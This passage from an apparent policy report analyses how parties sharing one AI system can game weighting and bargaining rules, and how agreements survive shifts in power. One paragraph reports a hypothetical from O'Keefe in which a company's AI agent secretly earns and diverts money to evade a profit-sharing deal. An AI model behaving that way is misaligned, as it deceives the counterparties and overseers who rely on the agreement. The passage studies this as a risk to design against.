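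Suppose the early maintenance slot is worth $60 to North, and the late slot is worth $20 to South and $50 to Isle. The late slot wins by $70 to $60. Without Isle, the early slot would have won, and North and South would have had $60 of value between them instead of $20, so Isle pays $40. By the same reasoning, South pays $10 and North pays nothing. Isle can reduce its charge by lying only if the lie changes the result, and it would then lose a slot worth $50 to avoid paying $40. If North claimed $80, it would win but have to pay $70 for a slot worth $60 to it.

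VCG mechanisms maximise total value exactly, and builders can adapt them to any fixed weights. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen report that, with some qualifications, a weighted sum is the only objective that a strategyproof rule can maximise exactly, even with payments. Builders who prefer the Nash product or want to help the worst-off party therefore cannot maximise that objective exactly and prevent lying by adding payments.

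The main moral objection to these payments is that they give richer parties more weight. If utility is the logarithm of income, someone with $50,000 will pay about ten times as much as someone with $5,000 for the same small gain in utility. A system that adds up dollars therefore counts the richer person's utility ten times as much, as Negishi weights do. Builders could multiply poorer parties' bids by a fixed factor and adjust the charges to match. But they would first have to find out who is poor, and parties would gain by hiding their wealth.

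Giving each party an equal budget of artificial credits would remove the advantage of wealth. But a party with no other use for its credits would spend them all, so charging credits would no longer discourage exaggeration. The credits would have to remain usable in later decisions, and even then a party that cares only about the current decision would have no reason to save them.

Companies can also pay raters for honest answers instead of charging parties for influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods of rewarding people for opinions that nobody can check against a correct answer. The simplest pays raters when they agree with one another. If 90% of raters prefer one answer and each match pays $1, an honest rater from the other 10% can expect about 10 cents, while one who hides their opinion can expect 90 cents. A more elaborate method, *Bayesian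 truth serum*, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so it need not punish unusual opinions. Such payments may motivate careless raters, but they will not stop someone who values changing the model more than the money. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think that payments to labellers are often impractical.

### False claims about outside options

Bargaining rules reward a party for seeming able to do well alone. In Tomasik's example, where the best compromises lie on the curve y = 100 − x²/100, the animal welfarists have a 20% chance of winning a fight. Suppose they persuade everyone that it is 30%. The disagreement point moves from (20, 80) to (30, 70), and the Nash product becomes

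(x − 30)(30 − x²/100)

Setting its derivative to zero gives x² − 20x − 1000 = 0, so the welfarists get 43.2 instead of 33.3 and the ecologists get 81.4 instead of 88.9. Most other rules that take account of outside options reward the lie about as much.

| Rule | Welfarists' utility at 20% | Welfarists' utility at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to the chances of winning | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Nash product with exponents equal to the chances | 26.2 | 38.5 |
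| Equal gains | 30.6 | 42.2 |
| Nash product | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 43.3 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 |

The ecologists may not believe the claim. If they still expect 80 from fighting but accept that the welfarists expect 30, the Nash solution gives the welfarists 37.7, so the welfarists gain even when the lie is only half believed. If the ecologists suspect a lie and fight, the welfarists get only 20. The full lie is worth telling as long as the chance of such a fight is below about 42%.

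Equal weights protect against lies about outside options only if nobody uses those options to adjust the weights. One way to make equal weights acceptable was to guarantee the ecologists the 80 points they could get by fighting. They would then gain a point for every point by which they overstated that figure. If they claimed 90, they would get 90, and the welfarists would get 31.6 instead of 44.7. The welfarists would still prefer this to fighting, so the bargain would not expose the lie.

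The builders' best defence against manipulation is to estimate each party's outside option from things they can check, such as chips, data centres and signed contracts. This works better for a company's computing capacity than for a state's secret weapons. Even an honest party may be reluctant to prove its strength if the evidence would help a rival attack it.

### Splitting and copying

If each party has equal weight, a party can gain by splitting into several. If one of three parties splits into three, there are now five parties, and its combined share of the weight rises from a third to three fifths. Similarly, the Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the United Nations General Assembly, because two of its republics, Ukraine and Belarus, had their own seats from 1945.

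Nash's bargaining rule also rewards splitting, because it gives each party an equal share of the gains from cooperation. Suppose separate systems would again leave North with 10 units, South with 28 and Isle with 2, and that sharing one system saves 60 units. Each party gets 20 of those units, so South ends up with 48. If South splits into three parts that each keep a third of its outside option, each of the five parties gets 12 units, and South's total rises to 64.

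| Rule | South as one party | South as three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per party | 33 | 60 |
| Nash bargaining | 48 | 64 |
| Exponents matching power | 70 | 70 |
| Random dictatorship by population, average | 30 | 30 |

A party gains nothing by splitting if its parts must share its original weight. Builders can therefore fix the list of parties in advance and, if a party later splits, divide its weight among the parts.

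Counting people protects against splitting but not against copying. The clearest risk today is one rater opening several accounts. If each of Isle's ten residents registers ten times and everyone else registers once, Isle has 100 of the 190 accounts, or 53%. Random dictatorship then gives Isle's project a 53% chance, even though nobody can gain by lying about which project they prefer. Checking identities would solve this for humans, but not for digital minds that can make real copies of themselves.

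VCG payments are vulnerable too. Suppose Isle registers as two parties that each claim the late slot is worth $100. The late slot would still win if either one were absent, so neither changes the result alone, and Isle gets the slot for nothing instead of paying $40. Two separate parties could do the same by agreeing to exaggerate.

### Incentives to arm

A faction that really raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30% gets the same reward as one that falsely convinces others it has. Checking claims does not deter the first faction, because its claim is true. Suppose each of Tomasik's factions can give up 5 points of utility for weapons that shift the odds 10 percentage points in its favour, and the Nash solution then divides the gains from peace. The table lists the welfarists' utility first, after subtracting any points given up for weapons.

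| | Ecologists don't arm | Ecologists arm |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarists don't arm | 33.3 and 88.9 | 21.9 and 90.2 |
| Welfarists arm | 38.2 and 81.4 | 28.3 and 83.9 |

Each faction does better by arming, whatever the other does. But if both arm, the odds stay at 20% and 80%, and each loses 5 points for nothing. The factions never fight, so the whole loss comes from preparing to bargain. States that build AI could also skip safety checks, as in the race that Critch fears if cooperation fails. A bargaining rule can encourage such a race even if cooperation is certain to succeed.

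Fixing the weights before anyone arms removes this incentive, provided that nobody expects to renegotiate them. If the builders want to reward some kind of strength, they can choose one that benefits others. If votes depend on investment, as in MacAskill's proposal for an international project, a state that wants more say has to help pay for the shared system. This still favours rich states, but others can use the system they help fund.

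### How the rules compare

In the table below, "proved" means that a published theorem or counterexample settles the question, sometimes under assumptions. "Worked" means that the answer comes from a numerical example in the preceding pages, and "argued" means that it is inferred from how the rule works. The answers about outside options and power assume that the parties cannot reopen the choice of rule or weights.

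| Rule | Can a party gain by exaggerating preferences? | By overstating its outside option? | By splitting or copying? | By acquiring power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, by population | Yes (proved) | No (argued) | Only by copying people (argued) | No (argued) |
| Equal weight per party | Yes (proved) | No (argued) | Yes (worked) | No (argued) |
| Equal weights with outside options guaranteed | Yes (argued) | Yes (worked) | Yes, if weights are per party (argued) | Yes (argued) |
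| Nash bargaining | Yes (worked) | Yes (worked) | Yes (worked) | Yes (worked) |
| Nash bargaining, exponents by power | Yes (argued) | Yes (worked) | No (worked) | Yes (worked) |
| Nash product, by population | Yes (worked) | No (argued) | Only by copying people (argued) | No (argued) |
| Random dictatorship, by population | No (proved) | No (argued) | Only by copying people (worked) | No (argued) |
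| Median rule | Only slightly (proved) | No (argued) | Only by copying people (argued) | No (argued) |
| VCG payments | No (proved) | No (argued) | Yes (worked) | Yes, through wealth (argued) |

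## Keeping an agreement when power shifts

Under several of these rules, a party gains nothing by acquiring power, as long as the parties cannot reopen the rule or its weights. States that share an AI system can usually reopen both by threatening to leave. Builders therefore want a *stable* agreement, one that no party would gain by leaving, and they want it to stay stable when the parties' outside options change.

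A stable agreement is not necessarily *legitimate*, whether that means that its terms are justified or that the people living under them accept them as rightful. Terms that South extracts by threats may last for decades even though nobody could justify them and the islanders resent them. A division by population may be fair and popular but collapse as soon as South can do better alone. Acceptance does not show that terms are justified either, because people who have heard only South's side may sincerely accept unjust ones.

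### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that states ever fight. One reason they do, according to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), is that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out when this leads to war.

Suppose an established state and a rising state divide 100 units a year. A war would settle the division for good but destroy 20 units of every year's supply. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance from next year on. If the established state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units a year, and the rising state can expect 24. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave the established state 60 units and the rising state 40.

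The rising state will not keep to 40 units, however. From next year it could expect 56 from a war, so it can demand at least that many and leave the established state with 44 or fewer. The rising state could offer all 100 units this year as compensation, which is 44 more than the established state expects from fighting. But the established state would then be at least 12 units worse off in every later year, so the extra 44 units would make up for less than four years of losses. If the established state cares enough about the long run, it attacks.

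Powell's general condition for bargaining to break down is that power shifts in one period by more than the parties save by not fighting. Here, the amount that the rising state could secure by war jumps by 32 units a year, while peace saves only 20. Neither state is mistaken about the other's strength or motives. Fearon stresses that the established state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

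A concession can create the same problem if it strengthens the party that receives it. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press them further. A state might refuse to hand over data centres or a trained model for a similar reason. Powell explains that a series of concessions need not end in war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, which is an argument for transferring computing capacity in small steps.

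The rising state can also limit its own growth. If it could hold its chance of winning at 50%, it could expect only 40 units from a later war, so the established state could keep 60 and would have no reason to attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which shifts in power never lead to war when countries can negotiate over the sources of their power, as they do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. States that build AI could negotiate over chips, which inspectors can count, but they would find it much harder to limit improvements in algorithms, which a rival can develop in secret.

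*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on these models, finds that even a slow shift in power may cause a preventive war if it persists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

### Changing the weights as little as possible

When power shifts, the builders of a shared system can keep its weights fixed, change them just enough to keep every party in the agreement, or let the parties renegotiate from scratch. Tomasik's factions illustrate the difference. The best compromises again lie on the curve y = 100 − x²/100, where x is the animal welfarists' utility and y is the deep ecologists'. Suppose this time that the welfarists start with a 40% chance of winning a fight, so without a deal they can expect 40 and the ecologists 60. A machine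 with equal weights gives the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75, which both accept. The welfarists' chance of winning then rises to 70%.

If the weights stay equal, the machine still gives the welfarists 50. They can now expect 70 from fighting, so they leave. To keep them, the builders have to raise x to 70, which leaves the ecologists with 100 − 70²/100 = 51. There, the ecologists lose 1.4 points for each point the welfarists gain, so this outcome requires weights of about 0.58 for the welfarists and 0.42 for the ecologists. If the sides instead renegotiate by maximising the Nash product, (x − 70)(y − 30), the welfarists get about 77 and the ecologists 41.

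| Chances of winning (welfarists, ecologists) | Fixed equal weights | Smallest change that keeps both | Renegotiation by Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% | 50 and 75 | 50 and 75 | 52 and 73 |
| 70%, 30% | Welfarists leave | 70 and 51 | 77 and 41 |
| 40%, 60% again | Already broken | 63 and 60 | 52 and 73 |

Economists arrived at the middle column by studying people who help one another without contracts. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considers two people whose incomes vary from year to year. Their arrangement lasts only if, every year, each would rather continue than keep all their own income and receive no help in future. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, describe the most efficient arrangement of this kind. In each situation, there is a range of relative weights that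 both parties would accept. The current weights stay the same if they are within that range. Otherwise they move to the nearest end of it, which makes the party that was about to leave indifferent between leaving and staying.

For the factions, the welfarists' weight can range from 0.44 to 0.56 at the original odds and from 0.58 to 0.63 after the shift. It therefore starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.58. When the odds return, the ecologists can expect 60 from fighting and will no longer accept 51. The welfarists' weight then falls only to 0.56, which leaves them with 63 points instead of the 50 they started with.

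This memory is useful in a village, because a household that gives away part of a good harvest is in effect owed something afterwards and so is willing to give more. The memory is less attractive when the temporary advantage came from weapons, because the welfarists still benefit from those weapons after the ecologists have caught up. Builders could instead restore equal weights whenever both sides would accept them.

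Ligon and colleagues tested their rule on records from three Indian villages. It predicted households' consumption better than a model in which villagers share all their risks, and it fully explained how consumption responded to changes in income. It was worse at explaining who consumed most, since richer households consumed less than it predicted. The study is good evidence that people adjust informal agreements to keep those who might otherwise leave. But agreements are easier to keep in villages than in world politics, because neighbours can see one another's harvests and a village council can reprimand a household that breaks its word.

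Villagers' luck also changes. Suppose a coin toss decides each year which of two villagers gets the whole harvest, and each villager's utility is the square root of the fraction of it they consume. If they always share equally, each gets a utility of about 0.71 a year. Without sharing, each gets 1 in a good year and 0 in a bad one. The villager who has this year's harvest will share it only if next year's utility counts at least 59% as much as this year's. In Kocherlakota's version it counts only half as much, so equal sharing fails. But if one villager expected to get the harvest every year, no amount of patience would make sharing worthwhile. A state that gains a permanent lead in AI likewise has no bad years to insure against, so it will stay in an agreement only if cooperation gives it more than it could take for itself.

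### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

The parties may be able to avoid some of these problems by making a deal before they know who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before the lightning strikes.

In its main example, the United States and China each think they have a 50% chance of a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser one. Each side's utility is the logarithm of the number of units it controls, so a coin toss between 10,000 units and one is worth as much to it as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000.

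The gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. The table shows the fewest units each country would accept instead of racing, and how much of the total would be left to divide.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States accepts | Least China accepts | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
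| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both countries would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. On average, they also lose by waiting. If the odds are even today and equally likely to move to 90% for either side, the amount left to divide will fall from 98% to 60% either way. A country already ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share to settle early.

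Forethought also gives reasons for outsiders to want such deals. With two centres of power, people would have an alternative if one turned out badly, and those with different moral views could still make trades later. The uncertainty also puts the parties partly in the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer, because not knowing whether they will be strong gives them a reason to choose terms they could accept either way.

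The result depends heavily on the countries' attitude to risk. If each valued every unit equally, the smallest shares they would accept would add up to all 10,000 units whatever the odds, and a deal would save them only the cost of the race. The argument also offers little to a party already known to be weak, because uncertainty protects parties that might plausibly win. With a 5% chance of winning, Isle would accept as little as 1.6 of the 10,000 units instead of taking the gamble, and it would need some other reason to expect more.

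Private deals can also make a party's share depend on what people later discover. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Without a deal, she and Ben will each have 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben values all units alike, so he agrees to give Ava his 50 units if the theory is correct in exchange for six of hers if it is not. Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben can expect 50.4 units instead of 50. This trade does not require the two to disagree about the odds, unlike the weights in Critch's machine, which follow the parties' predictions.

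The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Claims on future resources could be just as hard to value, and people who can no longer earn much by working could not make up the loss from a bad sale.

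Forethought therefore proposes several safeguards. The parties might have to show they understand the deal, and might be allowed to stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claims. The terms could divide resources but exclude some uses of them, such as making weapons. A court, or a future AI model the parties choose in advance, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it.

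A power to cancel makes a deal safer but less binding. Whoever turns out to be strong will have every reason to argue that the original terms were a mistake. Forethought acknowledges that a judge would have to distinguish real errors of judgement from the regret of a party that lost a fair gamble. A cap on what each party can stake limits the damage without requiring anyone to make that distinction.

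### Who would enforce an early deal?

Once one country is confident of winning everything by breaking the agreement, neither damage to its reputation nor a court will stop it. Forethought considers several ways to enforce a deal without a higher authority. One is for the two countries to grow in step and respond to small violations before either gains a decisive lead. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The countries might even have to limit their defences so that each remains vulnerable to retaliation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

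The countries could also give AI systems the power to punish violations, including those by their own side, or build an impartial military force that AI systems control. But each country would have to verify that the other's enforcement system works as intended, and a force strong enough to restrain both would be well worth capturing. Forethought is fairly unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. These methods would also be least familiar, and so hardest to trust, early on, when the deal is most valuable.

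In a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the post that announced the article, OscarD suggested that the United States and China instead jointly build one superintelligence and give each country some influence within it. A single agent could trade one set of values against another more easily than two rival powers could, and it would avoid the threats and wars that might follow from dividing the universe into two camps. It would also enforce the agreement itself.

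In a more ambitious version, the two countries would agree only on how the system should learn about and reflect on morality. OscarD expects this to appeal to both, because each believes that a sound process would confirm its own values. Mongin distrusted this sort of agreement, in which the parties agree for opposite reasons. At least one country would be wrong, and it might try to withdraw when it realised this.

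A joint system would solve the commitment problem only once the countries had finished it, and only if neither could seize it or build a rival. Until then, either could leave with what it had learned. Afterwards, nobody would have an alternative to it, so the weights would be stable even if they were badly wrong. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, would prefer the two countries to cooperate by not building a superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make one safely.

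### Review, expiry and decisions left for later

A time limit reduces the damage from bad terms. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, which might otherwise have kept some of them from signing.

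But a time limit also lets a side that has gained power renegotiate the terms. If the factions' agreement expires just after the odds shift, they have to bargain again from 70 and 30, and the ecologists end up with 41. They would get 51 if a review could change the weights only as much as necessary to keep both sides in. Each side also has a reason to arm before the deadline, which could destroy the agreement early. A review that starts from the existing terms is therefore safer than one that starts from nothing. Intelsat's founders took some care over this by requiring in their interim agreement that the permanent one protect members' investments and let all members contribute to policy.

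In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe considers how to write agreements that will still make sense after advanced AI has transformed the world. The parties face *uncertainty* if they know the possible outcomes but not which will happen. They face *indeterminacy* if they do not know what is possible, like someone about to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has. Even an outcome they foresee may be so unfamiliar that they cannot judge what they will want when it arrives. A contract can list what each party owes in a few known outcomes, but not in outcomes that nobody has thought of.

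O'Keefe proposes that the parties commit now to accept some decisions that they or others will make later, within limits set in advance. Lawyers already have tools for this. An *option* holds an offer open, so Isle could keep the right to buy ten units at today's price. A *standard*, such as a duty to use one's best efforts, leaves the details to be settled once the circumstances are known. The parties can also agree to renegotiate after certain events or to accept an arbitrator's decision. Contract and treaty law can also release parties from their duties when circumstances change dramatically. O'Keefe mentions a renter whose neon signs became useless when wartime rules restricted lighting at night.

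That last tool is risky in an agreement between unequal powers, because a state that has just become dominant could claim that its own rise is the change that releases it. The drafters should state in the agreement that a shift in power is no excuse. Standards and arbitration carry a similar risk if the stronger party can choose the arbitrator or influence how the arbitrator reads a vague phrase.

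Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the Forethought post, would take the idea further and have the parties agree only on general principles of exchange, trusting wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This avoids locking in terms that later look foolish. But it gives Isle little protection unless the agreement also determines who those people will be and stops South from replacing them.

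An agreement may also fail because the parties' own AI systems evade it. *Law-Following AI 3*, by O'Keefe, imagines two companies, X and Y, that agree to split their profits and follow common safety rules. An AI agent working for Y could secretly earn money and send it straight to Y's shareholders, where X could not reach it. Expecting this, X might refuse to sign. To reassure each other, the companies could require all their advanced agents to obey the law and treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector check that they do. They could also agree not to use AI in a legal dispute unless both had equal access to it. O'Keefe says such terms would probably leave loopholes. They also rely on courts, so they would help two companies more than two rival states.

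### Terms that people accept as rightful

Governments and companies can agree on weights that the public rejects. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance cannot solve this problem. Social media platforms let far more people speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech, and the platforms lost users and faced tighter regulation. The public could respond the same way to a perfectly benevolent AI system.

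Abiri proposes three principles. Important rules should come from institutions that a community already treats as authoritative. The rules and the reasons for them should take a form that local people find familiar and credible. People should also be able to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can correct it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about what users may post, shows why the last principle is not enough. Its reasoned opinions can make content moderation less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

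These principles also apply to changing a shared system's weights. If a company raises one group's weight after private talks, everyone else sees only that the answers have changed. People can judge and contest a public rule that sets out when weights may change, by how much and after what kind of hearing. It would be hard to present "South can now leave and manage on its own" as a reason islanders should respect, so a rule that forces the builders to publish that reason may restrain them.

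Acceptance can also make an agreement more stable. Abiri cites research in which people were more willing to accept decisions that went against them when the authorities explained those decisions clearly and treated them with respect. If the welfarists would lose 10 points by breaking an agreement that their own supporters consider rightful, they would stay for 60 points instead of 70, and the ecologists would keep 64 instead of 51. This effect is probably strongest where leaders depend on public support. Acceptance does not prove that the terms are fair, because supporters may be badly informed, and people downstream of South's project may have no way to object.

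### How each set of weights survives a shift

Suppose again that separate systems for the three regions would waste 60 of the 100 units. South's share of the power then rises from 70% to 90%, while North's falls to 8% and Isle's to 2%. With separate systems, South could now get 36 units instead of 28, while North could get about 3 and Isle less than 1.

| How the regions divide the units | Before (North, South, Isle) | After | Does South stay? |
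|---|---|---|---|
| By power, updated | 25, 70, 5 | 8, 90, 2 | Yes |
| By power, fixed at the old shares | 25, 70, 5 | 25, 70, 5 | Yes |
| By Nash bargaining | 30, 48, 22 | 23, 56, 21 | Yes |
| Equally per region | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | No |
| In proportion to population | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | No |
| In proportion to population, with the smallest change that keeps South | 60, 30, 10 | 55, 36, 9 | Just |

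Weights that follow power keep South in the agreement, but they give it 90 units when slightly more than 36 would have been enough. North and Isle lose most of what they had, although they have broken no promise. Such weights also reward parties for arming. Fixing the weights at the old shares of power avoids this, but it preserves an advantage that may never have been deserved.

Equal weights are easier to defend and, within limits, fairly durable. South would not gain by leaving an equal division until its share of the power passed 83%, or a division by population until it passed 75%. Beyond those points, refusing to adjust the division drives South away. The smallest change that keeps South takes five units from North and less than one from Isle, a small loss if the alternative is three separate systems.

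Proportional rules allow such a small change because a slightly larger weight brings a slightly larger share. Under a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of units, the same change in weight could move all 100 units from one region to another.

Lotteries are much less robust than divisions. All three regions might accept a single draw for all 100 units, with chances proportional to their populations. But if North wins, South gets nothing and could get 28 units by leaving, even if its power has not changed. The draw itself therefore creates a commitment problem. Frequent small draws reduce this problem, because a region that loses one can still gain from the next.

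Whether an agreement lasts depends at least as much on what the regions would lose by separating as on the weights. If separate systems would waste 70 units, South could never get more than 30 alone, so it would have no reason to leave a division by population, however strong it became. If they would waste only ten, South would leave that division even with its original 70% of the power. And if one region could seize everything without loss, no choice of weights would keep it in the agreement.

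Builders can therefore help fair weights last by making it harder for a region to leave, for instance by spreading essential hardware among the regions or by giving each region an encrypted part of the model, as MacAskill proposes. The same measures would make it harder for Isle to leave if the others began to mistreat it, so Isle should insist on an enforceable right to a review before it gives up the ability to run anything alone.
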